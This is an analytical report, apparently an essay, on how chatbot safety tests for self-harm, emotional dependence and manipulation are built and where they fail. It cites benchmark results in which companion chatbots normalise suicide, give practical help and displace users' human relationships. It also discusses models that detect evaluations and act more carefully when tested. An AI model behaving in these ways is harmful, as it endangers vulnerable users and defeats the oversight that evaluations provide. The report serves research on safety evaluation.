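- User risk severity places each user message on a five-level scale, from no risk to suicidal action.
- Chatbot risk awareness records whether each reply recognised the risk, partly recognised it or missed it.
- Intervention behaviour records nine harmful behaviours, called red flags, and seven protective ones. The red flags include validating harmful beliefs, taking the place of professional care and displacing human connection. One reply can receive several flags.

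| Chatbot | Red flags per conversation | Conversations with five or more red flags |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, bully character | 17.4 | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend character | 15.9 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, therapist character | 15 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 12.0 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 4.5 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10.0% |

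The companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation and the general models 5.0. These averages make the two categories look more distinct than they are. Grok did no better than Replika, and the general models would average less than 3 without Grok. Three of the four companion entries are characters on one platform, Character.AI, and one of those is meant to be a bully. The test is strong evidence that these products replied badly in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about companion apps in general.

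The gap widened when the user had a plan. GPT-5.5 averaged 3.0 red flags with users who had suicidal thoughts and 1.3 with users who had a plan, while Replika's average rose from 6.0 to 18.0 and Grok's from 8.9 to 15.1. In 170 of the 240 companion conversations about a plan, at least one reply glorified or normalised suicide, moved the user closer to acting, or gave practical help.

A chatbot could also seem kind and still be unsafe. With users who had suicidal thoughts, the companion apps listened without judgement about 60% as often as the general models, but they referred the user to crisis help in only 5.4% of conversations, against 82.9% for the general models. Recognising the danger didn't guarantee a safe reply either. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet about the same share of them had five or more red flags.

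A model that does well overall in a crisis test can still do poorly on the behaviour most relevant to isolation, which matters especially for Owen. With users who had suicidal thoughts, the judge flagged GPT-5.5 for displacing human connection about 2.5 times per conversation, roughly as often as the Character.AI characters, compared with a rate of 4.0 for Grok.

Six experts checked the category definitions and mostly agreed with them. They did not check GPT-5.4's decisions against the conversations, so their agreement shows that the criteria are sensible but not that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. Two of the six disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", which Liao and colleagues then revised. Flags for this behaviour also rose the most in companion apps when the user had a plan, from 2.02 to 5.77 per conversation. Still, the difference between Character.AI and Claude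 is so large that only severe errors by GPT-5.4 could reverse it.

The first dimension records the simulated user's risk at every turn, and Liao and colleagues use it to identify the risk that the chatbot should have recognised. It is not a reliable measure of the chatbot's effect on the user, because each profile specifies in advance how the crisis escalates. If the simulated user becomes more suicidal over 20 turns, the cause may be the profile rather than the chatbot. Liao and colleagues leave dependency in longer conversations to future work.

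### Distress that emerges gradually

Peart and colleagues tested whether models respond as well to signs of crisis that emerge gradually as to the same signs presented all at once. A user in crisis might never say so. He might ask what to cook with an egg and some pasta, and mention that he isn't sleeping.

The researchers worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write a conversation of 21 ordinary requests, such as help with replying to a friend. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. For depression, the signs were withdrawal from others, poor concentration, poor appetite, low motivation and trouble sleeping. In some conversations all five signs appeared in the last message, and in others one appeared in every fifth message. Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond, from gently suggesting support to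 putting the user's safety before the task. Where they disagreed, the researchers used the lower standard.

| Model | Met the standard when signs came together | Met the standard when signs were spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

When the signs were spread out, GPT-5.5 at least suggested support in 71% of conversations, but the support workers usually wanted a firmer response. They wanted almost the same response however the signs appeared, so most models fell short of human practice, and a test with one alarming message would not reveal this gap.

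The size of the gap is less certain, because the judge read only the last message and the reply to it. A model that had urged the user to see a doctor at message 11 got no credit for that at message 21, and may not have repeated the advice because it had already given it. The researchers also tested the models without the safeguards that companies add to their products. None of the scenarios was specifically about self-harm.

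*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered suicide and self-harm directly. Twelve clinicians helped write 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. They ran these with 18 chatbots, producing 32,555 simulated conversations of up to 20 exchanges, and scored the conversations on 22 criteria. In about half of the conversations, they also told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that it should put safety first.

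The instruction reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, although many of the replies that no longer failed were only partly adequate. The failure rate stayed at 52% for responding to indirect signs of suicide risk and near 75% for responding to self-harm. A developer can apparently make a model much less likely to encourage dependence by telling it not to, but telling it to be careful doesn't help it notice a teenager's hints.

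These rates are higher than the failure rate in a typical conversation, because Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the majority view of clinicians in 91% of decisions, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 replies where one did apply, agreement was more moderate, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

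The researchers copied a conversation at a chosen point and continued it in two ways. In one copy the teenager accepted an offer of outside help, and in the other the teenager declined it. Without the extra instruction, the rate at which chatbots failed to address the teenager's emotional dependence on them was 17.6 percentage points higher when the teenager declined. The two copies were identical up to that point, so the refusal itself probably caused most of the difference. With the instruction, the difference was only 1.6 points.

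Some of the chatbots also saved the reasoning they produced before replying, and an automated judge compared it with their replies. Replies failed in 66% of cases where the reasoning had missed the risk, 58% where it had noted the risk but hadn't planned all the steps the criterion required, and 14% where the plan was complete. When the reasoning deliberately left out a step, it was almost always because the teenager had already refused help. That reason has some merit, since a user who keeps hearing about a hotline may leave, but the criterion still counted the omission against the chatbot.

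### Replies that encourage attachment

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots for replies that build attachment, not for self-harm. With advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff, they wrote rules that chatbots should be clear that they aren't human, protect users' relationships with other people, and not prolong conversations for their own sake. Nine behaviours count as violations, including flattering users, claiming to have feelings and offering to replace human company.

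The test uses 969 opening messages, including 322 that people sent to ChatGPT and 647 that are rewritten versions of others. Each message comes with the rules it might lead a model to break, which makes 3,147 checks in total. The researchers chose messages that had provoked violations in earlier models, so the results don't show how often chatbots break the rules in everyday use.

They tested 26 models. Grok-3 broke the rules in 67.3% of checks and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, in only 13.8%, the lowest rate of all. GPT-6 Astra was at 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 28.6%. Across all the models, offering to replace human company was one of the two most common violations, at 63%. Letting a model think for longer before replying made no difference in the one model they tested this on. (Grok-4.7 is newer than the Grok that did badly in MIRROR-Eval, so the result doesn't show whether it has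 also improved in a crisis.)

Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models, 15 of which had taken the first test, on 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no rule but a later one did. Grok-4.7's violation rate was 20.1% and GPT-6 Astra's was 24.0%. Part of the rise comes from the scoring, because a model failed a check if any of its replies broke the rule, so there were more chances to fail with several replies than with one. The user's messages were also fixed, so the user could not grow fonder of the model being tested.

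Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a violation is a behaviour earlier research links to risk, not a demonstrated harm. If a chatbot tells a user that it is always there for them, the test can record that sentence but not whether the user then cancels plans with a friend.

### What the judge can see

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users who got steadily worse, as Owen did. They were based on 18 reported cases of serious harm involving chatbots, covering suicide, psychosis, addiction and three other conditions. GPT-5 turned these cases into 2,160 scenarios and wrote the users' messages in stages of increasing severity. For suicide, the stages came from Klonsky and May's three-step theory. Four models replied to the messages, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply improved the situation, worsened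 it or did neither.

The models could see the whole conversation when they replied, but the judge saw only a description of the scenario, the latest message and the reply. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues limited what the judge saw because they wanted to know whether each reply suited the message it answered, and they were concerned that earlier replies would influence the judge's assessment of the current one.

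Scoring each reply separately makes sense for some purposes. A judge who had just read a terrible reply might mark the next one down even if it was excellent, and the researchers then couldn't tell at which stage replies went wrong. Separate scores let them show that models did worse when the signs were subtle. GPT-5's replies improved the situation 76.4% of the time at the first stage and 93.0% at the fourth. In the suicide scenarios, its overall rate was 91.9%. Euryale, a model that people use for companionship and role-play, made things worse in 58.7% of its replies to suicidal users.

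But a judge without the history can't detect repetition, and it could score every reply correctly while the conversation as a whole does harm. Suppose Owen says he is too tired to see his friends, and the chatbot replies that a quiet night sounds sensible. That is reasonable the first time. By the fortieth time, the chatbot is helping him avoid everyone he knows, yet the same words would get the same score. The judge also can't tell that Owen promised last week to ring his doctor and that the chatbot never asked about it again.

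The words "improves" and "worsens" also overstate what the test can show. GPT-5 wrote the user's messages in advance, so the user gets worse whatever the chatbot says. The scores are the judge's predictions of how a reply would affect someone. The scenario given to the judge also included the intended ending, which may have made its scores harsher, just as people often judge more harshly when they know that something went wrong.

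Giving the judge the full transcript solves only part of the problem. Mock and colleagues did this, but their transcripts ended after 20 exchanges. A judge given Owen's whole history would have to read months of messages and still infer from the text whether the chatbot had changed him.

### What developers report

OpenAI publishes scores for both self-harm and emotional reliance in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. OpenAI introduced the emotional reliance test in October 2025 and defined it as a check that the model doesn't produce content that breaks OpenAI's policies on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". A score of 1 means that no reply broke the policies. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the score rose from 0.507 for the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model to 0.976 for the October version.

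A newer version of the test uses simulated users who react to what the model says, in extended conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, gives the share of the model's messages that complied with its policies:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
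| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly lower on self-harm than the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway, and said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with actual users. OpenAI builds these tests from difficult cases, so a score of 0.901 doesn't mean one in ten ordinary replies about self-harm is unsafe.

The share of messages that fail also doesn't show how the failures are distributed across conversations. If GPT-5.6 Sol's violations were scattered at random, a conversation of 20 replies would have a 0.901²⁰, or about 12%, chance of containing none. If they were all concentrated in a few conversations, about 90% of conversations could contain none. The score would be the same in both cases, but in the second a small group of users would get very bad replies, which is a different safety problem.

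OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests that come closer to Owen's situation. They use conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI ran them with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, and reports significant gains for the new model. It also reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with users under 18 on both self-harm and emotional reliance. A safeguard that connects conversations could in principle detect that Owen has been getting worse since the winter, but the score still depends on whether the model's replies are safe, not on whether the user gets worse.

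Other developers report similar measures. Peart and colleagues note that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Claude Opus 4.1.

These figures depend on each company's own policies. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, participants at a March 2026 workshop on AI and suicide prevention broadly agreed that it isn't enough for developers to measure their own systems against their own criteria. The choice of rules can matter a lot. GPT-5.5 broke 27.2% of the EUDAIMONIA test's rules on its opening messages, while OpenAI's emotional reliance scores for its versions of GPT-5.5 Instant were all above 0.96. These scores don't contradict each other, because the models and messages differ, but they give very different impressions of how much the chatbot encourages attachment.

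### One exchange scored both ways

Persuasion tests and self-harm tests leave out different things.

| | Persuasion tests | Self-harm safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who the chatbot talks to | A volunteer or simulated persuadee, rarely in distress | A simulated user, usually in distress |
| What the chatbot is trying to do | Usually to persuade, on instruction | To reply as it normally would |
| What researchers score | A change in the persuadee's answers or actions | The chatbot's replies |
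| When the conversation starts | Before the persuadee's opinion has changed | Usually when a crisis or its warning signs are already present |
| Attachment | None | None, though some tests score replies that might encourage it |

The table describes the usual case, but there are exceptions. Some automated persuasion tests score the system's text instead of its effect, including several of the nine that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared. A safety test like SAFE-Teen can also start before the danger is obvious.

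A mild exchange can fall between the two. For example, Owen tells his chatbot that he skipped dinner with his friends because he was tired, and that they probably didn't notice. It replies that being tired is a good reason to stay in, that it hurts when people don't notice, and that it's glad he came to talk.

To score this as persuasion, an evaluator could give the same conversation to 500 people, give another 500 a neutral chat, and have everyone rate the statement "My friends care whether I turn up" from 0 to 100. Suppose the chatbot's group averages two points lower than the control group. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the evaluator would report no clear effect. In practice, few persuasion tests would include this conversation, because the chatbot wasn't arguing for anything.

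A judge scoring the reply for safety would check whether Owen had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether the reply encouraged self-harm. Neither happened, so the reply would pass. A judge applying Huang and colleagues' rules might object to the chatbot saying it was "glad" and record one violation, the same as if the chatbot had said it was glad to help a stranger with a spreadsheet.

Both results are reasonable for a single evening. The chatbot did accept without question that Owen's friends hadn't noticed his absence, but a tired friend might have done the same. If he has much the same conversation every night, the persuasion test has measured only the first night, and the safety test has produced a list of replies that each look acceptable. In the rough model of fading described earlier, the effect of nightly exposures levels off at about 30 times the effect of one, so a two-point shift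 would grow to around 60 points. No trial has shown that influence accumulates like this, and the eight-week trial of covert political arguments gives reason to doubt it. But an evaluator couldn't use either kind of test to find out whether Owen's shift is 2 points or 60.

Premise 6 therefore holds for the tests described here. None of them follows a user through many sessions, lets a bond form and measures whether the user ends up closer to self-harm. They measure some things that would matter if such influence exists, including how a chatbot treats a user's other relationships and whether it notices scattered signs of distress. If a model fails on these, its developer has good reason to worry about someone like Owen, but a pass is much weaker evidence that he is safe.

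### Whether good crisis replies are enough

Someone could accept all this and still think today's tests cover most of what matters. If the chatbot always replies well when Owen reaches a crisis, it may prevent most of the harm, however the attachment and the crisis arose. Suicidal crises are often short, so getting through one can save a life. Developers also have direct control over how a model replies but can do little about a user's loneliness.

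The argument can be written as a product of three shares:

share of attempts prevented = v × g × e

The share of attempts a chatbot prevents can be modeled as v × g × e, where v is the share of people at risk who let the chatbot see the danger in time, g is the share of those people who get a good reply, and e is the share of good replies that stop an attempt. Crisis tests measure only g. In an invented example where v is 0.6, g is 0.95 and e is 0.5, the chatbot would prevent 28.5% of attempts, and perfect replies would raise this only to 30%. Even with perfect replies, a chatbot would prevent more than half of attempts only if v × e were above 0.5, so a score of 100% on a crisis test doesn't establish that it prevents most harm.

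There is reason to think v is well below 1. Peart and colleagues cite a UK analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. If trained staff often miss the danger in person, a chatbot will probably miss much of it in text. Some people also decide to act within minutes and may not write to anyone first.

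Less is known about how much a single good reply from a chatbot helps. In trials, help after a suicide attempt made another attempt less likely, but much of that help was psychotherapy. A chatbot's reply might do less than that, or it might do more because it comes at the right moment.

Attachment to a chatbot could make its good crisis replies more useful. Someone who tells a chatbot things they tell nobody else gives it a better chance than a doctor of hearing that they are in danger. If they trust it, they may also be more likely to do what it suggests. This is the strongest argument that attachment can protect users, and it means that a developer who made the chatbot colder might lose some of the benefit of its crisis replies.

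But the same months could also lower e. A good reply usually encourages the user to contact someone, and by spring Owen may have stopped speaking to the people he would have called. Yuan and colleagues interviewed a companion user who had this problem. If the nightly conversations have helped convince Owen that he is a burden, he will still believe it after the crisis passes. He could be in danger again a week later, and the chatbot would have to recognise it and reply well again.

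## How influence through attachment could be tested

Researchers may not randomly assign people to a chatbot that encourages self-harm, although this would be the most direct test of the argument. Even if the participants consented, the researchers would be causing the harm they wanted to measure. An acceptable test must instead substitute a harmless act or an earlier sign of trouble for self-harm, use simulated people, or compare users whom a company has already exposed to the product.

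### Who can take part

Researchers usually protect participants by excluding those who seem vulnerable. This makes a trial safer but less informative, because these are the people a chatbot is most likely to harm. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and a chatbot affects only them. If screening removes four in five of them, the vulnerable share of the trial falls to about 0.4% and the average effect to about a fifth of its true size. The trial would need about 24 times as many people to detect that smaller effect.

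Screening at the start also can't identify everyone who will be in danger later. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. They add that people can move toward a crisis and back within one conversation. Researchers therefore have to watch for danger throughout a trial and step in. But the trial then tests a chatbot backed by a team of people, and Owen has no such team.

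Vulnerable people can take part more safely when researchers assign only something they expect to help, as in the trials of coping stories. Researchers could likewise give some lonely users of a companion app a version that encourages them to see friends, while others keep the version they already use. If the first group did better, the new version would be worth adopting, but the result wouldn't show whether the old version had been doing harm or just failing to help.

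The law can also hinder testing. According to EPC's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, AI companions would be classified as medical devices if researchers studied their harms in clinical settings, which prevents researchers from gathering the evidence EU regulators need.

### A trial with two random assignments

To test premise 3, that attachment makes people easier to influence, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that is relationship-seeking or one that is not. People would use their chatbot every weekday for four weeks, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. On the last day, the chatbot would push some people in each group, chosen at random, toward a harmless act, such as choosing a notebook over a mug as a thank-you gift.

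The table gives invented results for the share of people who choose the notebook.

| Chatbot | No push | Push | Effect of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not relationship-seeking | 60% | 64% | 4 points |
| Relationship-seeking | 62% | 74% | 12 points |

The extra effect of the push on people with the relationship-seeking chatbot is

(74 − 62) − (64 − 60) = 8 points.

The two chatbots differ by 10 points among people who were pushed, but they also differ by 2 points among people who weren't, perhaps because people in a better mood prefer notebooks. A trial that pushed everyone couldn't separate those 2 points from the other 8. The trial by Kirk and colleagues has this limitation for policy opinions, because all of its policy chatbots argued for the proposal.

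The number of people needed in each of the four groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.64 × 0.36 + 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.74 × 0.26] ÷ 0.08²

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.898 ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 1,100.

The 1.96 and 0.84 mean the same as in the earlier calculation for rare outcomes. About 4,400 people need to finish the trial, so it would have to start with about 4,900 if a tenth drop out. That is a little over twice the size of the four-week trial, which is expensive but possible. A simple comparison of two groups could detect an 8-point effect with about 1,100 people in total. The difference between two effects is harder to measure because it includes the random error of all four groups. If the extra effect were 4 points instead of 8, the trial would need four times as many people.

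Some experiments already vary warmth or rapport on a smaller scale. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) independently varies whether the AI's style is warm or plain and whether its replies draw on the participant's background, then records whether participants accept a recommended budget in a fictional scenario. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), some participants chat casually with one AI for five turns before a second AI tries to persuade both the participant and the first AI. These designs can show whether a friendly manner helps persuasion, but a five-turn chat is too short to produce a bond like Owen's.

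The extra effect could also be negative. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) reports experiments in which people imagined asking a company's AI representative for help. In one version, the AI first made small talk about the flu season, and this backfired. People seeking customer service may not want a social relationship, so the result may not apply to AI companions, but it is a reason for researchers to plan for an effect in either direction.

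### What a harmless act can and can't show

An 8-point result would be the best evidence yet for premise 3, but it would have more than one possible explanation because the researchers would have randomised the chatbot's behaviour rather than users' attachment to it. Warmer versions of the model in the four-week trial also agreed with users more, and people may take a suggestion from someone who agrees with them even if they feel no attachment. To help separate these explanations, researchers could have the chatbot try to persuade some people on the first day and others on the last. An extra effect already present on the first day would come from the chatbot's manner. If it appeared only after four weeks, attachment would be a better explanation, although growing trust in the chatbot's competence could also produce it.

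Dropouts could also distort the result. If people got bored with the colder chatbot and left, those who remained would be the ones who liked it most. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for a similar problem in their persuasion contest and found that people returned for the opinion follow-ups at similar rates whether their persuader was an AI or a human.

Even a clear result might not carry over to self-harm. People have little reason to resist choosing a notebook, whereas fear of pain and death holds most people back from suicide. A bond strong enough to influence which notebook someone picks might therefore have no effect on whether they harm themselves. The test could also underestimate the chatbot's influence. Attached people might ignore its suggestion about a gift but listen closely when it talks about their worth, because they have discussed that with it for months.

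Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by testing acts that require progressively larger sacrifices. After their five-day trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues asked people to suggest unusual uses for a household object. The AI offered some impossible suggestions, and the researchers led participants to believe that their bonus partly depended on giving plausible ones. Accepting a bad suggestion therefore seemed to cost participants money, so the task resembles following harmful advice more closely than choosing a gift does. The researchers explained the study's purpose to everyone afterwards, including people who had left early, and let them have their data deleted.

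There would be more reason to worry about self-harm if the extra effect stayed the same or grew as the acts required greater sacrifice, and less if it shrank to nothing. But the tests would include only harmless acts, so applying their results to self-harm would still require judgement.

### Signs that come before self-harm

Researchers could measure changes that might lead to self-harm, such as relying on the chatbot, withdrawing from friends or no longer seeking help, rather than measuring a harmless act. These changes are far more common than suicide attempts, so a trial of ordinary size can detect them. Researchers can also stop the trial if the changes get worse.

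An intermediate outcome can stand in for self-harm only if it predicts self-harm and changing it changes the risk of self-harm. It must also capture most of the ways the chatbot affects that risk. Otherwise, a chatbot could improve the intermediate outcome while making self-harm more likely in another way, such as by giving practical help.

The petition experiments show how a plausible proxy measure can fail. In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, how much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on opinions (0.87) but not with the effect on signing the petition (−0.15). Someone who checked only the first correlation would have wrongly trusted this measure to predict what people did.

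Help-seeking similarly failed as a proxy for suicide attempts in the trial of supportive letters to veterans, where it rose but attempts did not fall. If a chatbot makes people feel worse, more of them may also see a doctor, and the chatbot would then score well in a trial that counted appointments. It would be better to offer everyone the same referral at the same level of distress and record who accepts it.

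Reliance is just as ambiguous, because a rise in it could mean more danger or less. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) distinguishes reliance on a companion from over-reliance and examines which harms accompany particular behaviours. Treating the AI as a genuine companion coincided with harm most often, 27 times, and the most common harm was negative emotion. But people who are already unhappy may be more likely to treat an AI this way, and someone who relies on a chatbot may also tell it about a crisis in time to get help. Evaluators could also look for specific kinds of reply, such as one companion's repeated claims that a participant's romantic difficulties came from the participant's own attachment patterns.

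Withdrawal from friends is the most promising of these measures, because both theories of suicide described earlier treat a lack of connection as part of the path to suicidal desire. Researchers can also measure it in a randomised trial. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers tracked whether people preferred AI to humans for personal advice, how much time they spent with others and how satisfying they found that time. The sycophantic AI made contact with people feel harder and less rewarding.

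This is causal evidence for one step that Owen may have taken, and it comes from people who weren't selected for being in trouble. But finding a friend's company less satisfying is still far from harming oneself, and most people who see less of their friends never harm themselves.

Researchers could check these measures against trials of suicide prevention programmes, where they can ethically count attempts. If the programmes that reduced withdrawal most also prevented the most attempts, withdrawal would be a better stand-in for attempts. However, this would show what happens when people become more connected to others, and losing that connection because of a chatbot might work differently. Until someone runs this check, worsening measures are a good reason to change a product, but unchanged measures are only weak evidence that it is safe.

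### Simulated users who come back

A simulated user can't be hurt, so this is the only kind of experiment in which the chatbot could encourage self-harm and the evaluator could follow what happens. Existing crisis tests mostly last for one conversation. A longer version might work like this:

1. The evaluator gives the simulated user a history, a job, some friends and a calendar of events, such as a dinner invitation or a bad week at work.
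2. The user talks to the chatbot, and both keep a memory of the conversation.
3. Between sessions, the user decides what to do. He might accept the invitation or stay in and open the app.
4. The evaluator repeats this for a hundred sessions, then runs the same calendar with a different chatbot and with none.
5. A judge with access to the whole history compares how the user's life has changed.

This could reveal patterns that a judge of single replies can't detect. If the simulated Owen declines 40 invitations with one chatbot and 15 with another, the evaluator can read the conversations before each refusal and look for differences in what the chatbots said.

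The simulation may only reproduce its designer's assumptions. If the designer instructs the simulated user to trust the chatbot more after each kind reply, the user will be easier to influence by session 50, and the result will look like support for premise 3. Without such instructions, the language model's output will still reflect assumptions about how lonely people behave, which it may have learned partly from fiction.

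Evaluators therefore need to check simulated users against people. The *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset could help. It contains more than 30,000 turns of conversation from people who talked to an AI in several waves, along with their personality measures and the change in their views after each session. An evaluator could give a simulated user a real person's profile and first session, let it continue from there, and compare its later answers with that person's. The simulated users should also vary as much as real people do, since a simulation could match the average and still include no one like Owen.

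Checks of this kind have given mixed results so far. Dementaviciute and colleagues report that automated persuasion tests match human results well when they score arguments, but less consistently when they measure changes in belief or behaviour. A simulated Owen would have to get those changes right. They also cite a study of six models in six simulated settings, in which a model's tendency to manipulate in one setting was almost uncorrelated with its tendency in another (the average correlation was 0.055). An evaluator would need many different simulated people and situations.

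Real logs of crises are much harder to get than logs of ordinary persuasion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an analysis of 35,390 excerpts from Replika conversations, in which the chatbot sometimes introduced harmful content and sometimes went along with harmful content the user introduced. But users chose to share these excerpts, so the sample can't show how often such exchanges happen or whether any self-harm followed. A simulation could closely reproduce these excerpts and still misrepresent how a typical vulnerable user behaves.

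Models may also detect that they are being tested. A simulated user might write too neatly, never go off topic, or get worse on a schedule that no person would follow. If the model notices, it may be more careful than it would be with Owen. The EU's voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists the ability to detect an evaluation among the sources of risk. It also requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results are a fair guide to how a model behaves outside the test.

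One way to check whether a test reflects a chatbot's real behaviour is to compare its results with real use. Suppose a chatbot discourages users from seeing friends in 1% of its replies to simulated users but in 4% of its replies to similar real users. The test then understates the problem, whether because the model recognised that it was being tested or because the simulated users were unrealistic. Usually, only the company that runs the chatbot can make this comparison.

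### What companies could learn from their own users

A company can also run an experiment that outside researchers can't, by withholding a feature from a random group of new users. The feature could be memory of past conversations or reminders to come back, and the company could follow users with and without it for a year. These users would have come for their own reasons and would include people in crisis. Withholding a feature is also easier to justify than adding one that might be harmful.

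A large service would have enough users for this test. In the earlier calculation for rare outcomes, each group needed about 15,600 people, or 157,000 for the rarer of the two examples. Two groups of 157,000 would be about 3% of the users of a service with ten million.

New users are a better choice than existing ones because taking away a feature can itself cause distress, as it did when Replika removed erotic roleplay. The company also has to keep counting people who stop using the app. Otherwise, a feature that drove the most troubled users away would look safe.

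The hardest problem is that the company sees only what users write to the chatbot. It might count how many users mention suicide, but users may mention it more often to a warm chatbot even if the chatbot doesn't cause suicidal thoughts. Suppose each group has 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 have suicidal thoughts. If 60% of them disclose this in the group with the warm chatbot and 40% in the other, the company counts 600 cases against 400. The feature appears to have raised suicidal thoughts by half, although it only made people more open about them. That openness might even be a benefit if the chatbot responds well.

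Surveys sent to both groups would avoid some of this, since everyone would answer the same questions. Asking about suicidal thoughts is apparently safe, but people in the worst state may not reply. Linking accounts to health records would give better information on suicide attempts, but it would require explicit consent, and those who agreed might differ from those who didn't.

Usage data can reveal patterns worth testing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes users who repeatedly asked an AI what to say to a romantic partner and received complete messages to send, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait. Some of these conversations ran for more than 50 exchanges. The potential for this kind of disempowerment rose over time in user feedback data. The cause is uncertain and may be a change in who gave feedback.

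Incident reports are another source. Companies that sign the EU code commit to reporting a death to the EU's AI Office within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, directly or indirectly, and serious harm to someone's mental health within 15 days. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Companies have to describe the chain of events and look for cases in police and media reports. The companies' reports could include complete conversations that lawsuits only quote from. But they cover only the cases someone noticed, and they don't show how many of those people would have come to harm anyway.

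Regulators seem interested in combining these sources. At a July 2026 meeting with companies that had signed the code, the AI Office presented ways to assess risk with data on how people use models after release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

A company has a reason not to publish if it finds that the feature its users love most is harmful. Outside researchers could reduce this risk by agreeing with the company on which outcome to measure and how to analyze the data before anyone sees it, and by securing the right to publish whatever they find. They may not need to read conversations. The company could run their analysis on its own servers and return only totals, leaving out groups so small that a reader could identify someone. This protects users' privacy but makes it harder for the researchers to spot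 mistakes, such as a classifier that flags sad song lyrics as suicidal thoughts.

Users should also know that they might be in such an experiment. Many apps test features without asking each user, but a line in the terms of service is not enough for a trial expected to include suicidal participants. The trial needs independent ethics review and someone outside the company with the power to stop it.

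### What counts as harmful manipulation

Developers are more likely to run tests like these if their own rules or regulators require them. The EU code makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that companies must always assess. It defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

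Owen's case fits part of this definition. His conversations are long, and he hasn't noticed their effect. But nobody planned to distort his beliefs, so "strategic" is a poor description. Having many users probably doesn't mean that a chatbot targets a large population, either. The definition mentions damage to democracy and fundamental rights, but not self-harm or emotional dependence.

Another part of the code might cover him, because it requires companies to consider a wider list of possible risks, such as those to public mental health. However, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Kirk and colleagues produced attachment with a model from 2024, so a developer could argue that attachment doesn't qualify. A company might then have to report a death that followed months of attachment to its chatbot, even though it never had to test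 for attachment before release.

The EU's AI Act itself is broader in that its text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to AI systems with either the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour and causing significant harm, including to health. A chatbot could have that effect without anyone intending it. *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, on the same site, explains that the law could ban an AI used for emotional support, treat it as high-risk or require only transparency, depending on the system. A regulator would still have to show that the chatbot caused the distortion and the harm, and the evidence needed to show this is missing.

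The companies' frameworks are mostly about deliberate misuse. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so add to harm on a severe scale. Google places this threshold under misuse, where someone exploits the model to harm others, and calls it exploratory because the research is still early. For some other risks, the framework has a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such level for manipulation, although harm to a small share of users might fit best there.

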